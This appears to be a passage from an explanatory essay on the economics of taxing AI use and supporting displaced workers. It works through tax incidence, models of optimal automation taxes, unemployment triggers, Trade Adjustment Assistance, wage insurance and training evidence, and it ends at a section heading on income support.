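Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but a tax it paid wouldn't necessarily leave its shareholders poorer by the same amount. If Congress taxed AI use, the company could raise its prices, and its customers could then raise their own prices or hold down pay. The incidence of a tax is who ends up with less money, and how much less, after these adjustments. Who files the return hardly affects it; it depends mostly on who can easily switch to something else.

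For a competitive market, economists use a simple formula:

buyers' share of the tax = S / (S + D)

S is the percentage by which sellers cut supply when the price they keep falls by 1%. D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. Buyers bear 80% of the tax if S is 4 and D is 1, but 20% if S is 1 and D is 4.

Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 million a year for a system that processes claims, and a new 10% levy takes $100,000 of that. Suppose also that the insurer passes half of any price increase on to its policyholders and 30% on to its employees, through smaller raises, while its shareholders bear the rest.

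| Who ends up poorer | AI company passes on 80% | AI company passes on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's shareholders | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Insurer's policyholders | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurer's employees | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Insurer's shareholders | $16,000 | $4,000 |

The AI company pays the government the full $100,000 regardless of how much it passes on. If it passes on 80%, people who buy insurance or work for the insurer bear nearly two thirds of the levy.

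Anthropic would probably absorb more of a levy that applied to it alone, because its customers could move to OpenAI or Google. If every developer paid, customers could avoid the levy only by hiring people, running an open-weight model or doing without AI, so more of it would reach them. Anthropic has already committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, so it can't cut supply quickly and would have to absorb more of a levy at first. Over several years, investors could put their money elsewhere unless prices rose, and the burden would move toward customers.

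A tax on windfall profits is much harder to pass on, because a company's most profitable price is the same before and after the tax. An ordinary profits tax falls in between. Suárez Serrato and Zidar estimated from tax changes across US counties that workers bear 35% of corporate taxes, a figure cited in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). Workers' share of a national tax might be smaller, since a business can leave a county more easily than a country.

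A levy on AI could help some workers. If it makes an insurer's AI claims system more expensive, the insurer may keep more of its claims staff, and their pay may hold up better. The debate over taxing automation is mostly about whether that benefit is worth the cost to everyone else.

### The case against taxing what businesses use

Suppose a person does one task for $100 and AI can do it for $95. A 10% levy raises the cost of AI to $104.50, so the employer keeps the person. The work then costs $100 when it could have cost $95, and the government collects nothing. On another task, AI costs $50. The levy raises that to $55, the employer automates anyway, and the government collects $5 without changing how the work gets done.

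Diamond and Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should never make firms produce less from the same resources, even if it cares a great deal about equality. It can divide income however it likes by taxing what people earn and buy, and making firms less productive only leaves less to divide. Economists call this the production efficiency result, and it is the main reason many of them dislike taxes on machines, computing power and other things businesses use in production. Korinek and Lockwood use it to justify exempting businesses from a token tax.

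Such taxes can also add up along a supply chain. Suppose an AI developer sells $100 of model use to a software company, which adds $100 of its own work and sells the resulting AI assistant to a bank. With a 10% levy on each sale of AI, the developer owes $10 and adds it to its price. The software company then charges $210 before tax and owes $21. The total tax is $31, while a single company that did both jobs would owe $20. A value-added tax would come to $20 in both cases, because each business deducts the tax its suppliers paid.

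Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, makes this pyramiding his first objection to a compute tax. The tax hidden in a product would depend on how many companies helped make it, and firms would try to minimize taxable inputs instead of producing efficiently. His second objection is that owners would shift the burden to workers. Most of what a compute tax could reach is capital, and he expects owners to invest less, which slows productivity and eventually wages.

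Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to treating AI like cigarettes, which governments tax so that people will smoke less. It argues that a tax on all computing would also make medical research and translation more expensive, and it would rather tax AI services when the final consumer buys them. It asserts that the costs of using less AI would far exceed the benefits but offers no estimate. In the Tax Foundation's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that a tax to slow down railroads in the 19th century, or inventory software in the 1980s, would look bizarre today. He adds that tariffs on capital goods slowed US growth in the 1890s, and that weak investment in new technology helps explain why Europe has fallen behind the US since 2000.

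These are good arguments against a heavy tax on computing power or on business use of AI. They don't apply to a tax on household chatbot subscriptions, which the production efficiency result allows. The historical cases show that slow adoption is expensive, but not that a tax of a few percent would slow adoption much. The 1971 result also rests on the demanding assumption that the government can tax every good and every kind of labor at a separate rate.

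### When a tax on automation could help

Real governments can't do that. A claims clerk and a nurse who each earn $60,000 owe the same income tax, even if a machine threatens only one of their jobs. Several economists have asked what follows from limits like this. Most were thinking about industrial robots or routine office software, since the debate on taxing AI grew partly out of an older one on taxing robots, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

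#### If the government can't tell workers apart

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into routine ones, whom robots replace, and non-routine ones, whom robots make more productive. In its model, the government sees each person's income but not their occupation or hours, which limits how much it can help routine workers. If a routine worker makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours, a non-routine worker paid $80 an hour can make the same amount in 500 hours and claim the same support. More generous support makes this more tempting. A robot tax raises routine wages relative to non-routine ones, which reduces the temptation and lets the government redistribute more through the income tax.

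In this model, automation raises total tax revenue, so this argument does not depend on the reason Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave for a robot tax, which was to make up for the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay.

The tax should also be temporary. In the model, workers already in routine jobs can't change occupation, but young people can still choose one, and supporting routine wages permanently would draw young people into jobs that are disappearing. Rebelo and colleagues point out that once those young people have chosen, the government would again have a reason to tax robots to help the routine workers among them, so it would be tempted to break its promise to end the tax.

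*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) gives the same basic reason for a tax but assumes much less about how production works. Its formula mainly requires an estimate of how robots change wages at each level of income, for which it uses a study of US robots by Acemoglu and Restrepo. That study found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The resulting tax is small, and it could shrink as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen inequality. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

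These results probably don't carry over to AI, because the robots in the models hurt low-wage workers. If AI mainly replaces lawyers and programmers, a tax on it would protect some of the best-paid workers and could widen inequality. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) studies this case and finds that taxing AI becomes the best policy when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which it suggests could happen soon.

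#### If workers can't move or borrow quickly

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) offers another argument for a tax, based on efficiency rather than a preference for equality. It considers workers whose occupation a firm has automated. They need time to find other work and perhaps retrain, and meanwhile they can't borrow much against their future earnings, so a dollar of pay now is worth far more to them than a dollar in five years. The firm decides how much to automate using the market interest rate, as if its workers could afford to wait, and therefore automates too much too early.

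In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the US economy, the best policy slows automation so that the economy takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway through the transition. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The government wouldn't need the tax if it could give displaced workers enough money at the right time, so the tax and good support for those workers are partly substitutes. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the tax's benefit with wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per affected worker, far more in total than the US has budgeted for its program for workers displaced by trade.

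Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also study workers who are slow to move to other work. They calibrate their model to the automation of routine jobs after 1985, when only about 2.7% of affected workers changed occupations each year. At that pace, about three quarters would still be in the declining occupation ten years later. In the model, incomes in those jobs fell 12% by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. A temporary tax would have prevented any lasting loss to these workers.

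However, they found no gain from slower technical progress. The two tasks in the earlier example show why a tax is different. A small tax stops only the automation that saves $5, so it costs the economy little. If AI had never become good enough to do either task, the economy would also have lost the $50 saving. People often argue for taxing AI adoption and for slowing AI development as if they were the same policy. The calculation leaves out what firms learn by using a new technology, which would be a reason to tax it less.

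#### If firms damage one another's sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue for a much larger tax. Displaced workers are also customers, and a firm that dismisses people keeps all the savings while the loss of sales falls mostly on its competitors. The best tax per automated task in their basic model is

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

where ℓ is the spending that the industry loses when a firm automates one task and N is the number of firms. The formula charges each firm for the damage it does to the others.

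Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost pay and spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. In an industry with ten firms, the firm that automates loses $3.50 of that, and the other nine together lose $31.50. Suppose also that the added cost of integrating AI rises steadily from zero for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm will then automate 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would earn more if they stopped at 35%. A tax of $31.50 per automated task, more than 100% of the AI's $30 cost, would bring them down to 35%.

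In this model, firms automate too much even when they understand the problem, because each one does better by automating no matter what the others do. Tougher competition makes the problem worse, since a firm with many rivals bears less of the damage from its own automation. A monopolist would bear all of the damage, so it would automate the right amount.

The model's weak point is how it counts losses. In its basic version, firms produce as much as before and the price falls until everything sells, so the money they lose is saved by whoever is still buying. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly concede that when AI also raises output, a calculation in dollars understates what people can consume. In the basic version, owners also spend none of their profits in the industry. Letting them spend some narrows the gap between 66.5% and 35% but doesn't close it. The clearest sign of the trap would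 be profits falling during mass layoffs, which the authors say would take more displacement than has happened so far. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, as optimists expect, the formula would produce a subsidy for automation instead of a tax.

The paper is more convincing on which policies would change an employer's decision. If the government takes 21% of profits, a firm that saves $70 by automating a task still keeps about $55, so it automates just as much. A universal basic income wouldn't change the firm's decision either. Retraining and wage insurance help somewhat, because they restore part of the lost spending. So of the taxes on Anthropic's list, a higher capital gains tax would do little to slow automation, but a levy on business use of AI might slow it.

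#### How large the taxes are, and when they apply

| Model | What it taxes | Best rate at first | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Robots | 5.1% in the decade from 2018 | 2.2%, then 0.6%, then nothing once the older workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots | 1% to 3.7% (3.78% to 6.42% in an April 2022 draft) | May fall as robots spread |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Investment in automation | About 5% | 7% after a decade, roughly zero by year 25 |
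| Lehr and Restrepo | Technology that replaces routine jobs | 7.5% to 10% for ten years | Phased out |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Each automated task | Over 100% of the cost of AI in the example above | Falls as displaced workers recover their income |

All the rates except the last are modest. They apply to the price of equipment and similar technology, so they are not rates for a token tax. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), which compares four kinds of tax in the long run, finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. That fits the three models in the table whose taxes end up at or near zero.

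In models where workers adjust slowly, a tax on automation helps most early on, while people are still stuck in declining occupations. Anthropic, by contrast, would consider new taxes only after unemployment had passed its historical peak, when much of the displacement would already have happened. Its framework cites *Optimal Gradualism* and *Inefficient Automation* to support tax credits for employers that retain staff, not the taxes on automation that both papers recommend.

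### Whether US law already favors machines

If the tax system already favors machines over workers, a tax on automation might only offset that advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the US taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. For equipment and software, they put the rate at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous deductions for equipment explain about half of the decline.

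They also calculated that labor should be taxed at about 18% and capital at about 27%, taking into account how people respond to taxes and that employment is already too low for other reasons. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. A separate tax on automation would then be unnecessary, as Diamond and Mirrlees's result implies. If Congress left the other taxes alone, the best automation tax would be 10.15%, and it would raise employment by 1.14%.

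This automation tax would apply only to machines doing tasks in which people still have a comparative advantage. The case for it rests on what Acemoglu calls "so-so automation", which displaces workers but saves almost nothing, like the $95 task. A compute tax would also raise the cost of work that machines do far better than people. Acemoglu and colleagues' best package with an automation tax of 12.9% would cut the general tax on capital from 10% to 8.39%.

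Michel and Muresianu both deny that the tax code favors automation. In Michel's view, letting companies deduct equipment immediately treats it the same as wages, which they already deduct immediately. He puts the top federal tax rate on corporate profits at about 40%, counting both the company's tax and the shareholder's, and cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax rate on labor is 17%.

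Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. If the interest rate is 5%, a $100 machine that brings in $105 a year later just breaks even. With a 21% tax and an immediate deduction, the company saves $21 now and pays $22.05 next year, which is worth $21 today, so its tax on the investment is effectively zero. If the machine brought in $150, the company would effectively pay tax on the extra $45. The low rate matters to an employer deciding whether to buy one more machine. Michel's 40% is closer to what a very profitable AI company and its shareholders could eventually owe, provided the shareholders sell.

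Whether payroll taxes encourage automation depends on who bears them. Michel argues that workers bear the employer's share through lower pay, so the tax doesn't raise the cost of employing a person or give employers a reason to buy a machine instead. If pay can't adjust fully, for example because of a minimum wage, the tax does make people more expensive to employ. The two sides also give different accounts of labor's share of income. Acemoglu and colleagues report a fall from 63% to 56% between 1980 and 2017 in private businesses outside farming. Michel finds the share close to its average of 69%, but he uses income for the whole economy after taxes and depreciation.

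The 5% estimate predates the 2025 tax law, but the tax on a break-even investment in machines or software is probably still very low because immediate deductions are now permanent. This low rate is a reason to reconsider how the US taxes labor and capital in general, but a much weaker reason for a special tax on AI.

### Raising money or slowing automation

Casar wouldn't mind if his tax slowed the use of AI, and he also wants it to pay for jobs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax and so raises less money.

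Suppose employers spend $100 billion a year on AI before tax, and every ten percentage points of tax cut that spending by $10 billion.

| Levy | Spending on AI before tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $9 billion |
| 30% | $70 billion | $21 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 70% | $30 billion | $21 billion |
| 90% | $10 billion | $9 billion |

A 10% levy and a 90% levy raise the same amount, but employers use nine times as much AI under the 10% levy. Up to 50%, a higher rate both raises more money and deters more automation, so the conflict Gordon and Patel describe between these goals is milder at low rates than they suggest. The conflict gets worse if employers respond strongly to the levy. If a 10% levy cut spending on AI by 60%, it would raise only $4 billion.

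By keeping people employed, the levy can also preserve other tax revenue and reduce spending on unemployment benefits. For example, an employee who earns $60,000 costs the employer $64,590 with its half of the payroll tax. If AI could do the job for $62,000, a 10% levy would raise that to $68,200, so the employee would stay. The government would lose the $6,200 it would have collected on the AI, but it would keep $9,180 in payroll taxes from the employer and employee, plus income tax, and it would pay no unemployment benefits. If the employee would quickly have found a similar job, however, the levy would save the government nothing and cost the employer $2,590 a year.

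Gordon and Patel find the same conflict in a tax on the computing power used in training. The tax would discourage training, and it would raise less as training became more efficient. A windfall profits tax would avoid the conflict because it wouldn't deter anyone, but it might not raise much for years. They prefer strengthening existing taxes on capital income, which could pay for support without discouraging AI in particular.

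A government with two aims normally needs two policies, and Anthropic's framework uses third-tier taxes to raise revenue and second-tier regulations and incentives to slow displacement. To support the second-tier measures, Anthropic cites *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), by Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, for the idea that governments should steer or stagger a technology's rollout when the disruption is large and the means of redistribution are imperfect. A flat tax per token would steer automation poorly because it would charge the same for a token that helps a nurse read a scan as for one that replaces a clerk.

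Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if people permanently had less work, because they tie income more tightly to employment. Designing a third-tier tax to preserve jobs would therefore be odd. If the levies on AI use are meant only to raise money, it would make sense to exempt business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, but the framework doesn't mention such an exemption.

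### Switching to AI that the tax doesn't cover

An employer can avoid a levy on AI by replacing its staff with AI that the levy doesn't cover. The workers then still lose their jobs, and the government gets no money to support them.

Suppose Anthropic charges a company $100,000 a year, and an equally useful open-weight model would cost $108,000 to run, including servers and engineers. A 5% levy would raise the price of Anthropic's model to $105,000, and the company would stay, but a 10% levy would raise it to $110,000, and the company would switch. Anthropic could keep the customer by cutting its price to $98,000, or $107,800 with tax, but then its shareholders would bear part of the levy. A cheaper untaxed alternative would shift more of the levy onto AI companies and lower the rate at which they start losing customers. The tax of more than 100% in the layoff trap example would almost certainly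 drive customers away, though a 5% tax might not.

Foreign models raise a similar problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) attributes the objection to Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, who argues that a domestic tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and require a surveillance apparatus to enforce. The paper favors a levy on the value of AI, or a withholding tax on payments to foreign AI companies, over a tax on the number of tokens. Under a withholding tax, an American customer would hold back part of the bill and send it to the government. That could work for a subscription to a foreign service, but an employer that downloads a free Chinese model makes no payment to withhold from.

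Michel warns that AI development would move offshore as well. A tax on American data centers or chips makes this a serious risk, since a company can build its next data center in another country. The risk is smaller with a tax based on where the customer is, as Irwin and colleagues propose.

Companies could also avoid the tax by moving work abroad. An American bank, for example, could close its call center and hire a foreign contractor that uses untaxed AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and they suggest international coordination or a border adjustment. Border adjustments in carbon policy charge importers for emissions that the producer's own government didn't tax. Customs officials can estimate the emissions from a ton of steel based on how the plant made it, but an adjustment for AI would be harder to run because a foreign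 call center's invoice doesn't show how many calls a machine answered.

Anthropic also calls it essential that its proposed rules on the pace of displacement apply uniformly, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market" to its competitors. The layoff trap model supports this. If five of the ten firms in the earlier example agreed to automate less for their joint benefit, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks while the others stayed at 66.5%, and each of the five could earn more by breaking the agreement.

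Unlike a levy on AI sales, a limit on how quickly employers could dismiss people would cover an American employer whether it used Claude, a foreign service or an open-weight model on its own servers. But it wouldn't bind that employer's foreign competitors, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it would deal with them. It also wouldn't cover employers that replace people by not hiring, which accounts for most of the shortfall among young workers so far.

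## When support would start and how it would reach workers

Anthropic's proposal ties the start of support for displaced workers to the national unemployment rate, with tiers at about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks. It gives much less detail on who would qualify, how much they would receive and for how long.

### What the unemployment rate misses

Official statistics generally count people without jobs as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Suppose 5 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed, a rate of 5%. If 5 more lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises to 10%, which is Anthropic's second tier. If those 5 stop looking instead, they drop out of the labor force, and the rate is 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. The first tier still applies, even though just as many people have lost their jobs.

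The U-4 rate in Casar's bill would do better in some cases. It would be 10% if all 5 had given up because they believed there was no work for them, but 5.3%, the same as the official rate, if they had gone back to school or retired early.

Anthropic wants governments to watch four other signals: labor force participation, underemployment, wages, and labor's share of income. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It would fall in this example, but it also falls when a population ages. Underemployment includes people who want more hours than they can get. If an employer cut ten people from 40 hours a week to 20, it would eliminate the equivalent of five full-time jobs without making anyone unemployed. Wages and labor's share of income would show the kind of damage in Korinek and Suh's model, where everyone keeps working while pay collapses.

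Anthropic sets no threshold for any of these signals. It isn't clear whether second-tier support would begin if pay fell by a fifth while unemployment stayed at 5%. Anthropic also doesn't explain what should happen at 7% unemployment, how long a rate would have to last, or who would decide that a tier had started. It suggests a small government unit to track AI in each sector of the economy and flag early signs of trouble. Congress would still have to act on the unit's warning unless it had already written the response into law.

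#### Triggers that fire late and switch off early

The US has had an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. The Extended Benefits program can add 13 or 20 weeks after a person's regular benefits run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. The basic rule, as the Hawaii Department of Labor describes it, requires a state to pay 13 extra weeks when its insured unemployment rate over the past 13 weeks is at least 5% and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

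The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of workers in jobs covered by unemployment insurance. It leaves out graduates who have never had a job and people whose benefits have run out. The Department of Labor (2026) recorded 1.87 million weekly claims in mid-July, a little over 1% of covered workers. The national rate would have to roughly quadruple to reach 5%.

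The comparison with earlier years becomes a problem if unemployment stays high, for example if a state's insured unemployment rate has been 2% for years, then jumps to 6% and stays there.

| Year | Insured rate | Average of the two previous years | Rate as a share of that average | Extra weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 2% | 300% | Yes |
| Second | 6% | 4% | 150% | Yes |
| Third | 6% | 6% | 100% | No |

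In the third year the extra benefits stop, even though jobs are no easier to find. That rule would be especially bad for lasting displacement. In *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese recommend removing the comparison with earlier years and having the federal government pay the full cost of the extensions.

A state can also start extended benefits based on its total unemployment rate, but Chodorow-Reich (2022) lists the strict thresholds as a potential shortcoming of the system. A Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would rewrite the triggers that use the total rate. Anthropic also favors extensions that are automatic and uniform across states, and notes that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions because the existing triggers can activate late and unevenly. Anthropic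 doesn't propose its own threshold.

### Proving that AI caused a job loss

With a trigger based on the unemployment rate, the government doesn't have to determine why each person lost their job, which can be very hard to do. If a bank adopts AI, merges with a rival and closes 40 branches in the same year, even its managers may not know which dismissed clerks lost their jobs because of AI.

New York is the first state to require employers to disclose when AI automation causes mass layoffs, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. An employer may not know the cause or may prefer to give a different one, so the notices are probably more useful for statistics than for deciding who receives payments.

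Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, shows how hard it can be to base support on the cause of a layoff. In its later form, the program paid for retraining and provided extended unemployment benefits for up to three years to workers who stayed in training. Workers or their representatives first had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) notes that this decision took considerable discretion, because a firm facing more imports might also have been automating.

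Decisions about who qualified for help varied widely. For more than six years after the trade adjustment program began, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in the next two years as the Reagan administration became stricter. Some investigators were much more likely than others to approve applications from the same industry. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

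Most people who lost work to imports got nothing from the program. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Workers who did get help may have benefited, though the evidence conflicts. In 2012, the research firm Mathematica estimated that the program cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned. Participants had given up earnings while they trained, and the study followed them for only four years, which included the Great Recession. In 2018, Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. He found that people who retrained gave up about $10,000 of income during the program but earned $50,000 more over ten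 years. His comparison is fairer because workers could not control which investigator they got, and the longer period matters because training takes time to raise earnings.

The program's authorization expired at the end of June 2022, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Baseline Projections* (2026) records.

#### An AI version of trade assistance

Proposals to extend the program to automation go back at least to a 2019 bill, the TAA for Automation Act. The Federation of American Scientists later proposed a broader version that would cover workers displaced by AI and robots, with an online training platform and emergency funds. Anthropic's October 2025 post included Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning's plan, Automation Adjustment Assistance, which would have initial funding of about $700 million a year.

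Trade assistance spent $441 million on 21,286 participants in 2021, or about $20,700 each. At that cost per person, $700 million would help only about 34,000 people. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so a rise of one percentage point in unemployment would mean about 1.7 million more people out of work, 50 times as many as the money would help. Mittal and Manning would let the program grow or shrink with the amount of displacement, and much depends on whether that would happen automatically.

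The 1974 trade law provided for a trust fund that was supposed to grow automatically with imports, but the government never put it into operation. Equitable Growth suggests that a similar fund could draw on taxes on those who profit most from AI. The organization would make most support available to all displaced workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs, with extra help for particular harms. Otherwise, a well-paid worker who lost a job to AI might get far more than a low-paid worker whose employer went bankrupt. The government could presume that people in high-risk occupations qualify for the extra help, without requiring proof.

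Anthropic mostly takes the broad approach too. The main exception is second-tier support for industries with acute AI displacement, where someone would have to decide which industries qualify.

### What each tier would pay

Anthropic describes most of its measures in a few sentences and attaches no dollar amounts to them.

| Tier | Measure | Who would get it | What it would provide | For how long |
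|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs | Extra income, up to a cap | A limited time |
| 1 | Retention tax credits | Employers that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles | A tax credit | Several years |
| 1 | Training grants | Training programs with links to employers | Training for jobs in demand | No period given |
| 2 | Longer unemployment insurance | People drawing unemployment benefits | More weeks of benefits | An automatic extension, length not given |
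| 2 | Industry support | Workers in the hardest-hit industries | Income support, retraining, help with job search and moving | No period given |
| 2 | Basic-needs payments | Displaced workers whose benefits have run out, and new job seekers who can't find work | Monthly payments | No period given |
| 3 | Common benefit floor | People out of work for a long time | A similar amount for everyone, whatever they used to earn | Longer as the job market worsens |
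| 3 | Basic income, as a candidate only | Everybody | A regular payment | No period given |

Unemployment is below 5%, so Anthropic wants the first-tier measures now, along with wider capital accounts. All of these are based on the assumption that displaced workers can still find jobs.

#### Wage insurance

The US has tried wage insurance as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could skip the program's training and receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. A person who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $5,000 a year. In most years, each worker could receive at most $10,000 in total, and workers earning more than $50,000 in the new job did not qualify.

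With those limits, the program would do little for many of the office workers Amodei worries about. An analyst whose salary fell from $90,000 to $45,000 would reach the cap in a little over five months, and one whose salary fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would get nothing. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei describes a more generous version that pays the whole difference between the old and new salaries. But while those payments lasted, the first analyst would have the same income from a $30,000 job as from a $45,000 one, and so no immediate financial reason to choose the higher-paying one.

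To test whether wage insurance works, Hyman and colleagues used records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied, who could not get wage insurance at any age.

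Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference faded to zero after four. Not counting the payments, they earned over $18,000 more over four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. They returned to work about three months sooner and did not end up in lower-paid jobs. Hyman and colleagues calculate that extra taxes and savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the program's cost.

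The size of the earnings gain depends partly on the correction for disability benefits. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary of the study, charts a gain of only about $10,000 before the correction. The younger workers may also have stayed out of work longer because they could draw extended benefits while training. Hyman and colleagues tested this with simulations and concluded that it did not explain the result. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and the program's training might have similar long-run effects on jobs and pay.

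A Canadian trial in the mid-1990s had much weaker results. The Earnings Supplement Project enrolled 8,144 displaced workers and offered wage insurance to a randomly chosen half. The insurance would pay 75% of the difference in earnings, up to $250 a week, for up to two years from the date of the offer. Voyer (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, reports that the offer raised the share who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the offer, average earnings were 4.6% lower than in the comparison group, perhaps because some people had accepted worse jobs. The offer hardly changed how long people drew unemployment benefits, so it cost the government $1,340 per person over that period instead of paying for itself.

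| | US program | Canadian trial |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers compared people | Just over and just under age 50 | By random selection |
| Share of lost pay covered | Up to 50% | 75% |
| Deadline for finding a job | None within the two-year benefit period | 26 weeks |
| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points higher over two years | 4.4 points more in full-time work within six months |
| Effect on the government's budget | A net saving | A net cost |

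Canada's trial chose people at random, which is the stronger method, but it also gave them a deadline to find a job, so it is a poor guide to a program without one. Six in ten people who received the offer didn't find a job in time, and only two in ten received a payment. In the US program, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany's wage insurance also had few participants, possibly because people had to apply before starting the new job. Congress could leave out both the deadline and the requirement to apply before starting work.

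Wage insurance for all displaced workers might still work less well than the American program. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for that program, and employers didn't know who they were. If all displaced workers were eligible, employers could offer lower pay and expect the government to make up part of the difference. People who went back to work sooner might also take jobs that others would have gotten, which would reduce the gain for workers as a whole.

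#### Retention tax credits

A retention credit would go to the employer. If an insurer automated claims processing, for example, it could earn the credit by retraining its clerks to investigate fraud. The main difficulty is paying only for moves that wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose the government pays $5,000 for each employee who changes roles, and a company moves 100 people, 80 of whom it would have kept without the credit. The government would spend $500,000 to save 20 jobs, or $25,000 per job.

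Tax officials would also have to judge whether a role had changed substantially or only been given a new title. Anthropic acknowledges that retention credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, as happened with a pandemic credit for employers that kept their staff. Amodei argues that governments should be willing to accept the costs and inefficiencies of such measures because productivity gains from AI would probably offset them. His argument is more convincing if the gains are as large as he expects. A retention credit also would not help graduates who have not found a job.

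#### Training grants

Anthropic favors training people for particular jobs with particular employers. One proposal in its October 2025 post, from Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass, would pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee.

The evidence for this kind of training is unusually good. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants. The programs trained people for jobs in fields such as health care, manufacturing and information technology, then helped them find work. Participants earned 14% to 38% more than the comparison groups in the year after training. In the three evaluations that followed people longer, the gain was still 12% to 34% after five to eleven years. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, and less from more people being in work.

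These programs screened applicants with interviews and often reading and math tests. The random selection came after the screening, so the comparison is fair, but the results may not apply to people who would have failed the screening. Most participants had low incomes and no college degree. A course that raises a $20,000 salary by a quarter is very useful, but it wouldn't help someone who had just lost a $90,000 job as much. Two of the most successful programs trained people mainly for office and computer work, which AI may now be able to do.

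Older government programs have a weaker record. In a national trial, Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to different levels of help at over 200 job centers between 2011 and 2013. Personal help from staff raised earnings by 7% to 20% over 30 months. Also offering money for training had no apparent benefit in that time. This result is less conclusive because only a minority of job seekers were offered training money and many of the others found it elsewhere. Congress could reasonably pay for more staff at job centers whatever it decides about training.

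More recent data are encouraging for workers in jobs exposed to AI. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared people in 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help with job search. The researchers found that the earnings gain from training for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work. The trainees weren't chosen at random, so they may have been more determined than the people in the comparison group. Trainees would also have fewer jobs to move into if AI became able to do the less exposed work too.

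### Income support at 10% unemployment

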